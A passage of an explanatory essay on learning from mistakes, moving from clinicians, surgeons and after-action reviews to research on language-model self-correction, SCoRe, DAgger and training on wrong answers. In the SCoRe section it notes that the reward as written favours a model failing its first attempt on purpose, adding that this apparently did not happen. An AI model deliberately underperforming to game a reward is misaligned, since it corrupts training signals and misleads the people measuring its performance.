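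Both authors adopt Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue brings back an answer stored in memory. Recognition allows near transfer. A nurse, for example, can assess a baby she has never seen because the signs are familiar. But recognition alone can't produce adaptive transfer, because a case with a new structure has no stored answer. Some physicians, however, sense that a case fits no category they know and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Past errors might help people notice such cases by showing them where familiar patterns stop working.

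Weak cues are much harder to learn, and people apply them inconsistently. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality test scores and built a statistical model of how each clinician weighted the scores. On new patients, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The models had no information that the clinicians lacked, but they applied the same weights every time. A review of 136 comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine, found that statistical methods beat human judgment in 63, did about as well in 65 and did worse in eight. When cues are this weak, people who change a sound rule after each bad result will make their judgments less consistent.

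### The hot-stove effect

Mark Twain observed that a cat that jumps on a hot stove will avoid cold stoves too. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that learning from results can have the same effect. People repeat what worked and drop what didn't, so they stop learning about any option that disappoints them early.

Suppose a new treatment succeeds in 60% of patients and the standard one in 50%, and a doctor abandons the new treatment the first time it fails. The chance of five successes in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so there is about a 92% chance that the doctor abandons it within five patients. On average, this takes two and a half patients. Abandoning the treatment spares the doctor from seeing it fail again, but also prevents the doctor from learning that it was better than the standard one.

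A doctor who overrates a poor treatment keeps using it and sees it fail, but one who underrates a good treatment may stop using it and never discover the mistake. The errors that remain therefore tend to be underestimates. Denrell and March show that this biases people against risky and new options in particular. A risky option can turn out badly the first time even if it is good on average, and people may do a new one badly until they have practised it.

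Trying each treatment on more patients before judging it reduces the bias, but it also prolongs the use of poor treatments. Suppose the doctor uses every new treatment on ten patients and keeps it if at least five recover. The chance of wrongly dropping the good treatment falls to 17%. But a poor treatment that succeeds 40% of the time is also used on ten patients. It fails six of them on average, whereas the first rule would have stopped it after one failure, and the doctor still keeps it 37% of the time. Denrell and March make the general point that whatever protects good options from hasty rejection also makes people persist longer with bad ones.

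Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that using a disappointing option less often, instead of dropping it, doesn't remove the bias either. Suppose a treatment works 60% of the time, and the doctor treats nine more patients if the first recovers but only one more if the first does not. After a good start, the doctor's observed success rate will average 64%, close to the truth. After a bad start, it will average 30%, because one more patient can't outweigh the first. Since 60% of doctors have the good start, the average estimate across all doctors is about 50%.

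Learners can also avoid too much because they overlook relevant features. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* reports simulations and an experiment in which a similar bias arose because people attended to only some of an option's features. A doctor might see a drug fail in two elderly patients, overlook their age and stop prescribing it to anyone, and so never find out whether it works in younger patients. The shopping agent's rule of always going back was too broad in the same way, and following it would have kept the agent from discovering that the rule was wrong.

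The arithmetic shows what would happen if people learned this way, but they don't always do so. Fujikawa reports in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* that earlier research on decisions from experience reached mixed conclusions about how well the effect describes actual choices. Professionals can also learn from their colleagues. A doctor who has given up a treatment can still learn about it from a colleague who uses it.

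### Surgeons' records

Hospital records let researchers compare what professionals learn from their own results with what they learn from their colleagues' results. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) studied a form of heart bypass surgery done without stopping the heart. The technique was new in the late 1990s and required additional skill. The data cover 71 surgeons and 6,516 operations in Massachusetts from October 1999 to September 2009. The study counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards, which happened in about 3% of cases.

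KC and colleagues estimated how a patient's odds of death during or after an operation depended on the surgeon's earlier successes and failures, and on those of other surgeons at the same hospital. They adjusted for the patient's age and illnesses, the date, the hospital and the surgeon's overall performance. This table converts their estimates into the change in the odds of death associated with one additional earlier case.

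| Earlier case | Change in odds of death | Statistical significance |
|---|---:|---|
| Surgeon's own patient died | +19% | p < 0.05 |
| Surgeon's own patient survived | −0.7% | p < 0.05 |
| Colleague's patient died | −3.5% | p < 0.10 |
| Colleague's patient survived | −0.02% | Not significant |

Surgeons did worse after their own failures, and better after their own successes and their colleagues' failures. The first two rows look lopsided because survivals are much more common than deaths. After 97 survivals and three deaths, a surgeon's odds of losing a patient would be about 17% lower than at the start, so experience as a whole still helped.

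The evidence on colleagues' failures is weaker than the paper's title implies. The estimated effect of those failures misses the usual 5% significance threshold, and so does the difference between that effect and the effect of colleagues' successes (p = 0.08). KC et al. had no information about what surgeons knew of one another's cases. They found that results at other hospitals made no significant difference, which fits the idea that surgeons learned from people they worked with.

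KC and colleagues explain the pattern by how people attribute failure. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on whoever failed, so they see a lesson only in other people's failures. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach proposed a similar explanation for their guessing games, that people tune out when they fail. The surgical data can't test either explanation, because nobody recorded what the surgeons thought.

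KC and colleagues also report that surgeons with more successes learned more from failure. Their estimates imply that a further death was associated with better later results only for surgeons who already had about 276 successes. The average surgeon in the study performed 92 of these operations in ten years. For most of them, earlier successes would have reduced the apparent harm of a failure but not made it beneficial.

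### Case mix and chance

A surgeon whose patients become sicker will have more deaths, both earlier and later, even without having learned the wrong lessons. KC and colleagues adjusted for recorded risks and found no significant correlation between a surgeon's earlier failures and the recorded risk of later patients, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out unrecorded changes in risk. Changes in patients could also make a surgeon seem to improve. A surgeon who reacted to a death by turning away difficult patients would have better results without operating any better.

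*The Relationship Between Cardiac Surgeon Experience and Patient* found that high-risk and low-risk bypass operations were spread fairly evenly among surgeons with different lengths of experience. Senior surgeons' results are therefore less likely to reflect a different kind of patient, but an individual surgeon's patients may still have changed after a death.

Chance makes individual records hard to interpret. If many equally skilled surgeons each performed 100 operations with a 3% risk of death, about 5% would have no deaths and about 8% would have six or more, at least twice the expected three. In the study of surgeon experience, the median surgeon had performed 103 operations. A quarter of surgeons had less than a fifth of the deaths expected for their patients, and another quarter had at least 1.4 times the expected number. Much of that spread could be luck, so a surgeon who tries to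 work out why six patients died instead of three may be trying to explain a difference that was due to chance.

Deaths are also a crude measure of error. If a surgeon makes a serious mistake and the patient survives, the operation counts as a success in the study, and the surgeon may see it as one too. Comparing how surgeons learn from good and bad outcomes is therefore only a rough guide to how they learn from right and wrong decisions. The records also cover only one type of operation, performed on different patients, so any improvement is near transfer.

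### Whether the misconduct findings affect the surgical data

Francesca Gino, the third author, later lost her position at Harvard over other research. In June 2023, Harvard asked journals to retract four articles she had co-authored because of concerns about data tampering, according to Many Co-Authors, a project by six of her collaborators. The surgical study was not one of the four. Lee, Mao and Paulus report in *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino* that Harvard's investigation concluded she had committed academic misconduct, and that the university revoked her tenure in May 2025. Gino denies wrongdoing.

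The collaborators asked Gino's co-authors to report who collected the data for each joint paper. Both co-authors of the surgical study replied, and the Many Co-Authors table records no involvement by Gino in collecting its data. Nobody has vetted these answers, according to the site. The answers are still somewhat reassuring, and the misconduct findings give no specific reason to doubt the surgical data. The uncertain estimates and possible changes in case mix are better reasons for caution.

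### A larger study with a different curve

*Giving up learning from failures* (Lee and Park, 2024) followed 307 surgeons who performed bypass operations in 133 Californian hospitals between 2003 and 2018. As a surgeon's own failures accumulated, their performance first improved, then levelled off and finally declined. The decline began later for surgeons with elite training, certified expertise and a specialisation in patient care.

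Lee and Park suggest that each failure gives surgeons another opportunity to learn but reduces their motivation to do so, and that the loss of motivation outweighs the opportunity only after repeated failures. They expect elite training and certification to keep surgeons motivated for longer by making them more confident that they can learn. As in the Massachusetts study, the explanation goes beyond the data, because death records don't measure motivation.

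Both studies found that repeated failure can go with worse performance, but the first few failures seemed harmful in Massachusetts and helpful in California. The Massachusetts surgeons were learning a new technique, while the Californian study covered bypass surgery more generally. The results may differ because surgeons needed some mastery before they could tell what had gone wrong. This is a guess, but it fits the Massachusetts finding that failures were less harmful to surgeons with more successes.

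Both patterns may be specific to work where failure means a death. Davis reports in *Tepper School Study Finds Not All Failures Lead to Learning* that Lee and Park expect such work to produce stronger negative emotions, and probably more biased explanations, than jobs with lower stakes. Some of the deaths were also beyond the surgeons' control. The residents who made errors on head scans in a training course had a written explanation for every case, and their errors could not kill a patient.

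### Reviews after the event

Organisations can try to provide the explanations that results alone do not. In an after-action review, which the US Army has used for decades, a team compares what it intended with what happened, discusses why the two differed and decides what to do next time. A 2013 meta-analysis by Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli, covering 46 samples and 2,136 participants, found that reviews improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations. A 2021 meta-analysis of 61 studies by Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur found an effect of 0.79. By the smaller estimate, the average person or team that held reviews would outperform about 75% of those that did not.

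These effects are large, but they may not come from learning from errors alone, since a review usually covers what went well too. They also don't establish far transfer, because a team that reviews one exercise and then does better on the next may have learned something specific to that exercise.

In Kahneman and Klein's terms, a review can improve people's chance to learn the cues that predict outcomes only where such cues exist. A team that failed through bad luck may agree on a plausible cause and change a sound procedure. Discussing several cases together, including successes that followed the same procedure, would make this less likely.

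Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, which doesn't require an actual failure. Team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and spend two minutes writing down why. The leader reads out a reason first and the others follow, which makes it easier to voice doubts that people tend to suppress once an organisation has committed to a plan. Kahneman and Klein present the technique as promising but report no trial of whether it improves decisions.

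### Training against biases

In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues tried to give people clear feedback on errors they would normally never notice. Participants either played a computer game or watched an instructional video about biases in judgment, including confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The game had players make decisions, then showed them how biased their choices had been and let them practise again.

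Immediately after one session, the games had reduced bias by roughly a third or more and the videos by about a fifth or more. At least two months later, the reduction was nearly a quarter or more for the games and about a fifth for the videos. Personal feedback therefore seems to have added to the benefit of instruction, although players also got practice that viewers did not. People who only watched a video, and so made no errors in training, still got most of the lasting benefit.

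The participants knew that the follow-up tests were part of the same research, which could have reminded them to watch for bias. In 2019, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge removed that reminder. They trained 290 graduate students in business and related programmes to resist confirmation bias. The students also solved a business case about whether a racing team should compete despite a history of engine failures, and nobody told them it was connected to the training. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and the tempting choice is to race without looking for evidence against it.

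Students who had the training before the case chose to race less often than those who had it afterwards. This is better evidence of transfer than a repeated questionnaire because the students had to recognise for themselves that the lesson applied, which the Tower of Hanoi solvers usually failed to do. However, the timetable, rather than random assignment of individual students, determined who trained first, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The outcome was also a single decision in a classroom exercise where caution was right, so a student who had merely become more cautious would have done well. A second case in which the evidence favoured racing could distinguish caution from better judgment.

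## Can a language model find and correct its own mistakes?

A language model that checks its own answer may have no outside signal of whether it is right, whereas a surgeon at least learns whether the patient survived. The model can still correct a mistake. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that had to find the remainder of 192 divided by 7 in the last step of a maths problem. It first answered 1. The researchers then asked it to correct any error in its solution, and it gave the right answer, 3.

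Intrinsic self-correction means that a model corrects its first answer without being told it was wrong. This repairs only that answer, but checking one's work could itself be a general skill, and a model that learned to catch its errors in maths might also catch them in programming.

### Detecting, locating and fixing an error

To correct the remainder deliberately, the model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the faulty division and fix it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested these abilities separately. GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat attempted 500 of the harder problems in GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, and Li then examined what each model could do with its own wrong answers. The study appeared in January 2026, but GPT-3.5-Turbo dates from 2023 and Claude 3 Haiku from early 2024. DeepSeek has used the name DeepSeek-Chat for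 several successive models, so the name alone doesn't identify the version tested.

| Model | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Fixed | Fixed when given its own guess at the faulty step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

Claude 3 Haiku fixed almost three times as many errors as it recognised. A model can get a problem right on the second attempt by solving it again, even if it noticed nothing wrong with the first. The 81.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo is also less impressive than it looks, because Li asked only about wrong solutions. A model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

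Two of the three models did worse when Li gave them their own guess at the faulty step, perhaps because the guesses were bad. Li writes that these hints hurt all three models, but the third, DeepSeek-Chat, fixed eight of its 30 errors with them and five without.

Li also proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to correct. Li bases this on DeepSeek-Chat, which was the most accurate model and fixed the smallest share of its errors. But that share was calculated from only 30 errors, and its 95% confidence interval, 6% to 35%, includes the other two models' shares.

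### What one round of revision does to accuracy

In ordinary use, a model doesn't know which of its answers are wrong, so revision can spoil right answers as well as fix wrong ones. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, h the share of right answers that revision spoils, and c the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Then:

new accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right, then revises them, making 10% of the right answers wrong and correcting 20% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy falls four points, to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. Although it corrects wrong answers at twice the rate at which it makes right ones wrong, accuracy falls because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

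Revision raises accuracy only if the gain, (1 − a)c, is larger than the loss, ah. Dividing both sides by (1 − a) gives the break-even condition:

c > h × a/(1 − a)

At 80% accuracy the multiplier a/(1 − a) is 4, so a model that spoils 10% of its right answers has to fix more than 40% of its wrong ones to improve its accuracy. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the multiplier rises from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 95% accuracy, a model that spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it fixes every error.

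Equivalently, revision helps only if a < c/(c + h). With the rates in the example, that threshold is two thirds, so a model that starts at 50% would rise to 55%. If the rates stayed the same in every round, the model that started at 80% would fall to 76%, then 73.2%, and keep approaching two thirds.

How often a model fixes or spoils its answers depends on what it sees when it revises. In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after reading worked solutions by another model, Mistral. It fixed 32 wrong answers and spoiled 114 correct ones. When the models swapped roles, Mistral fixed 263 and spoiled only ten.

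### The 2023 result

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of the gains in early, optimistic reports of self-correction depended on the answer key. Researchers had checked each answer against the key and let the model revise only the wrong ones. The model therefore couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one (h = 0), so its accuracy couldn't fall. Under this procedure, GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense multiple-choice questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%.

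Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same questions fell to 38.1% after one round of revision. On a sample of 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after a second. None of the four models that Huang and colleagues tested improved on any of the reasoning tasks. The researchers concluded that the models could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

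Huang and colleagues did not publish how many answers GPT-4 fixed and how many it spoiled, but Reitich worked out the limits. GPT-4 went from 191 right answers to 183 in the first round, so it spoiled eight more than it fixed. Because only nine answers were wrong to begin with, it must have fixed between zero and nine and spoiled between eight and 17.

Two other weaknesses had made self-correction look better than it was. One was that some methods used many responses per question, such as debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses, debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. The other weakness was a poor first prompt. On one writing task, an earlier study had given the model fuller instructions for the revision than for the first draft. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions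 in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8%, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

### Newer models and checkable answers

The 2023 conclusion that language models cannot find and correct their own mistakes no longer holds, though revision is still unreliable. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models on three kinds of task. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no questions about a text, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on cause-and-effect problems.

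Llama-3.1-8B made one of the largest gains, from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but the gain is somewhat suspect because 17.4% is oddly low for this model. The marking software has to find a final answer in the model's text, so a second attempt can score higher just because its layout makes the answer easier to find. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that this kind of format repair can be mistaken for self-correction in small and mid-sized models. The gain also depended on the low starting score. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones. At those rates, a model that started at 80% would have dropped to about 72%.

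The wording of the request matters too. Zhang tried five wordings on 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy on the yes-or-no questions. When the wording pressed the model harder to change its answer, the model changed more right answers to wrong ones, and the extra wrong answers it fixed were too few to make up for them.

Revision works much better when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles called SAT problems, in which the solver must choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that every condition in a list is met. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only means going down the list. They also used BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. This table shows the results for three of the five models tested, as percentages of all problems.

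| Model and task | Before | After | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6 | 92.7 | 14.5 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH multiple choice | 39.0 | 42.8 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, SAT | 97.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0 | 85.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

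Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed many wrong answers on both tasks, but on BBEH it also changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones, while on SAT it changed none. Across BBEH problem types, revision also tended to help more where answers were easier to verify, although other language models rated how verifiable each type was. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote using the same amount of compute, so Huang's objection about compute still applies.

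False alarms seem to cause most of the damage. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science test, five models without extended reasoning spoiled 342 correct answers and fixed 233 wrong ones. In 69.6% of the spoiled cases, the model had reported an error that didn't exist. Accuracy fell most on the easy questions, as the break-even condition predicts, because the models had initially answered the most of those correctly.

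Models can also miss real errors because the errors are their own. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), models that correct an error when it comes from a user often leave the same error uncorrected in their own output. The failure rate averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced that rate by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the errors but didn't do so unprompted.

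### Going back to the faulty step

A child who notices that 341 can't be the answer to 324 − 65 still has to work out which column went wrong. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) made this search easier for language models by having them write one step at a time, each a single observation, calculation or deduction. When an answer was wrong, the model had to name the first faulty step. Software then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there.

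Models that kept the beginning of an answer and retried the rest were two to four times as likely to succeed if that beginning was free of errors. The beginning was error-free in about 60–80% of cases when the models worked in separate steps, compared with 30–45% when they wrote ordinary running text and had to quote the faulty passage. These figures depend on three stronger models' judgments of where the first error was, and all three picked the same step only 51% of the time.

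When the researchers told the models which answers were wrong, the method improved on ordinary step-by-step reasoning by 20–40%. Telling them made it impossible to change a right answer to a wrong one, as in the early studies that used the answer key. When the models had to judge the answers themselves, they recognised 68.3% of their wrong answers but also rejected about a third of their right ones. They changed 10.9% of the right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 6.2% of the wrong ones.

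Samanta and colleagues then had the software restore the original answer if the model rejected it but couldn't name a faulty step, or if it was still rejecting its answers when its attempts ran out. This turned the average loss into a gain, and the method did better than two earlier ones for seven of the eight models. The models could often locate and fix an error once they knew it was there, so detection was the weakest of the three abilities. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the method may succeed partly because it gives the model several more attempts.

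### Models that check as they reason

Developers now train many models to write out long reasoning before they give a final answer. These reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep checking it, which looks like self-correction. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight such models. More than 90% of the checks confirmed the model's existing answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up between 17% and 48% of the output but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

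This measure leaves out errors that a model corrects before it first states an answer. A model that made a mistake in the third line of its reasoning and corrected it in the fifth would count as right on its first try. So the result shows that checking a finished answer adds little, but not that reasoning models rarely correct themselves.

### Why other people's corrections fall short

If asking a model to check its work isn't enough, developers can train it to, for example by having it imitate corrections written by an expert or a stronger model. Robotics researchers had already found a problem with learning by imitation. A driver who always stays in the middle of the road never shows how to get back from the edge, so a program that copies the driver won't learn how to do so.

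Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how fast such errors can grow. Suppose a task has T steps, and the learner errs with probability ε at each step while in situations that the expert's actions lead to. The learner can leave the expert's route at any of the T steps, and might then get up to T steps wrong. The expected number of extra mistakes can therefore reach εT². With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, that is 100, so this limit doesn't rule out a mistake at every step.

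Few tasks are that unforgiving, but errors can accumulate quickly even in a simple one. Suppose a program must write alternating 0s and 1s by switching from the last digit it wrote, and it fails to switch 1% of the time. After one failure, every digit is wrong until a second failure puts the sequence back in step. A formula that Ross and colleagues quote gives an average of about 29 wrong digits out of 100.

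DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) lets the learner make its own mistakes. The learner attempts the task, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken. The learner then trains on all the labels collected so far and tries again. After enough rounds, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most about uTε plus a constant, where T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate, and u is the most extra mistakes one wrong step can lead to if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps gives a limit of about one extra mistake plus the constant, instead of 100.

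The improvement depends on several conditions. The error rate is now measured in the situations the learner gets itself into, and the learner must be capable of a 1% error rate there, which may be harder than on the expert's route. The expert must also be able to recover quickly from a wrong step. If one wrong step ruins everything that follows, u is as large as T and the bound is εT² again. The number of training rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT. The proof also assumes a simpler problem than training a language model, so it is only a guide for these models.

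A language model writing a long solution is in the same position as the driver, because each step depends on the text before it. An expert's solution doesn't contain the model's mistakes, so it can't show the model how to continue after making one. Errors from the model's own attempts, called on-policy errors, therefore matter in training. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) adapts the idea by having the model begin a task and an expert model finish it. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), a small model and its teacher take turns acting, while the teacher labels what the small model should have done. This method consistently improved results on held-out software tasks, but those tasks were of the same kind as the training tasks.

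Kang and colleagues found that training two models on a third model's corrections made practically no difference to how often the two models corrected their own wrong answers. The third model had written solutions to about 6,000 maths problems, all ending in the right answer. The researchers varied the share of solutions in which it first gave a wrong answer and then corrected it. When none of the solutions contained a correction, one of the trained models followed a wrong answer with a right one 5.0% of the time, compared with 5.3% when all of them did. The other model's rate was 4.1% with no corrections and 3.6% when every solution contained one.

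### Training a model on its own first attempts

In 2024, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed SCoRe, a method that trains a model to correct the errors it is currently making. They first tried fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on revisions it had produced before the training began. In one version, the model imitated its successful revisions. In another, they paired its wrong solutions with right ones and trained it to imitate the change from wrong to right. The table gives results on held-out competition maths problems, as percentages of all problems.

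| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitating successful revisions | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Imitating wrong–right pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right–right pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Fine-tuning failed in two ways. The first was the drift that Ross and colleagues had described. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old wrong answers and worse at correcting its new ones. Second, the model learned not to change its answers. When the training data included examples in which a right answer stayed right, the model never turned a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one.

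Ordinary reinforcement learning solves the first problem, because the model always works on its current errors, but it doesn't solve the second. The model can earn the same reward whether it solves a problem on the first attempt and repeats the answer, or makes an error and corrects it. Repeating is easier to learn on the training problems, but it doesn't help when the model gets a new problem wrong.

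SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, the model earns reward only for its second attempt, and a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It can't get ahead by improving the first attempt, so it has to learn to make useful changes. In the second stage, both attempts earn reward, with a bonus for progress:

bonus = α × (second reward − first reward)

A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If the multiplier α is 2, correcting a wrong answer on the second attempt adds 2 to the reward, and changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts 2. A model that is wrong and then right earns 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, while one that is right both times earns only 2, so the reward as written favours failing the first attempt on purpose. That doesn't seem to have happened in maths, where first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

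Revision lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points after. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. The model fixed about 10% of its initially wrong answers before training and 14.5% after. It mainly learned when to leave an answer alone, though it did not stop revising altogether.

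SCoRe also found that combining revision with voting worked better than voting alone. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while 16 first attempts and 16 revisions, followed by a vote, raised it by 10.5 points.

An experiment with programming shows why the model's own errors matter. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short programming problems and tested it on another. Fine-tuning on wrong–right pairs was almost as good as SCoRe at repairing faulty programs written by a different model (59.8% against 60.6%). When each model revised its own programs, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while the SCoRe model's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%. This is near transfer, because the new problems were also short programming exercises. They did not test whether a model that had learned to correct its maths could also correct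 its code.

### Starting from half a failed solution

*Reflective Recovery* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a simpler method that needs no reinforcement learning. A model attempts each of 3,000 difficult maths problems eight times. Software cuts each failed attempt off halfway and has the model continue from that point five times. It then fine-tunes the model on the continuations that reach the right answer. The model sees the first half of the failed attempt but doesn't learn to imitate it.

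The comparison model trained on the same number of ordinary correct solutions. All the training was in maths, but the tests included programming (LiveCodeBench) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The table shows accuracy in percent for models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights.

| Model and test | No extra training | Correct solutions | Reflective Recovery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7B, competition maths (AIME 2025) | 30.0 | 34.7 | 37.5 |
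| 7B, programming | 34.4 | 35.0 | 36.5 |
| 7B, science | 49.1 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| 14B, competition maths (AIME 2025) | 40.0 | 43.3 | 45.3 |
| 14B, programming | 48.3 | 53.1 | 55.3 |
| 14B, science | 57.5 | 59.4 | 60.3 |

Compared with training on correct solutions, Reflective Recovery raised scores by 1.5 and 2.2 points in programming and by less than one point in science. Chen and colleagues interpret this as an ability to self-correct that generalises across subjects. But they measured only final accuracy, which can also rise because a model makes fewer errors in the first place. On one set of maths problems, the trained model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times and the comparison model wrote it 60 times, but the phrase doesn't show that a correction followed or that it was successful.

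The two sets of training data also differed in more than errors. The model had failed every Reflective Recovery problem at least once, so those problems were probably harder. A solution that ends in a wrong answer may also have been correct up to the halfway point, in which case the model learned to finish correct work rather than recover from mistakes.

Chen and colleagues also report that Reflective Recovery keeps improving with more data, while training on correct solutions stops helping. However, their method kept improving only when they added a second round of data, made from attempts that had failed again after the first restart. With first-round data alone, its AIME 2025 score fell from 40.0% to 33.3% as the training set grew from 8,000 to 10,000 examples. The model trained on correct solutions fell from 35.3% to 30.0% over the same range.

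### Testing correction in another subject

A direct test would train a model to revise its answers in maths, then measure, in a subject it wasn't trained on, how many wrong answers it fixes and how many right ones it spoils. Most of the recent evidence doesn't come from such a test. The *BiVerify* method (November 2026) seems to repair answers well. Of 288 wrong answers that it corrected at some stage, 261 were still right at the end, but all 288 were maths problems. *Projected Distillation* (2026) tested whether models trained on maths corrections had kept their abilities in general knowledge and programming. This checks for negative transfer, not for better correction.

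In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a teacher model supervised a student model's own attempts at programming or science problems, and the student generally improved at maths as well. This on-policy training transferred between subjects, but probably by passing on the teacher's knowledge of maths. The choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the training problems.

There is better evidence that models can transfer one part of error detection, recognising when a problem is likely to be too hard for them. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), models learned to decide, before attempting a maths or science problem, whether to solve it themselves or hand it off. When given 722 programming problems without further training, they chose to solve 95–99% of the easy ones themselves but only 11–33% of the hard ones. This skill is useful in any subject, but it is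 easier than finding the error in a particular answer, because a model may only need to recognise what hard problems look like.

The ability to use someone else's feedback may also be general. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to solve maths problems over several turns of conversation with a teacher. The trained model was no better than before at solving programming problems on the first attempt, but it improved more over the conversation when the teacher gave it feedback based on test results, so the gain came from how it responded to correction. It still needed a teacher who could see the test results, whereas intrinsic self-correction has no such outside signal.

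## What does a model learn from training on wrong answers?

A developer with an answer key can identify a model's wrong answers and train the model on them. The training can penalise a wrong answer, so that the model becomes less likely to give it. It can pair the wrong answer with a right one, so that the model can learn from the difference. Or it can have the model imitate the wrong answer as if it were right. In one study, this was associated with large gains in subjects outside the training data.

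### What a penalty does

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a score for every possible token, called a logit. The probability of a token w depends on its own logit, z_w, and on the logits of all the others:

p_w = e^(z_w) / (the sum of e^(z_v) over all tokens v)

A penalty changes every logit in the direction that lowers the wrong token's probability, p_w, and it changes the logits that affect p_w most by the largest amounts. By the quotient rule, p_w rises at a rate of p_w(1 − p_w) as the wrong token's logit rises, and falls at a rate of p_w × p_v as the logit of a rival token v, with probability p_v, rises. With a step size of 1, one penalty therefore lowers the wrong token's logit by p_w(1 − p_w) and raises each rival's logit by p_w × p_v.

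Suppose a model has to write the remainder of 192 divided by 7, which is 3. It writes "1" and incurs a penalty.

| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "1" (penalised) | 0.60 | −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24 | 0.50 |
| "3" | 0.30 | +0.6 × 0.3 = +0.18 | 0.38 |
| "5" | 0.10 | +0.6 × 0.1 = +0.06 | 0.11 |

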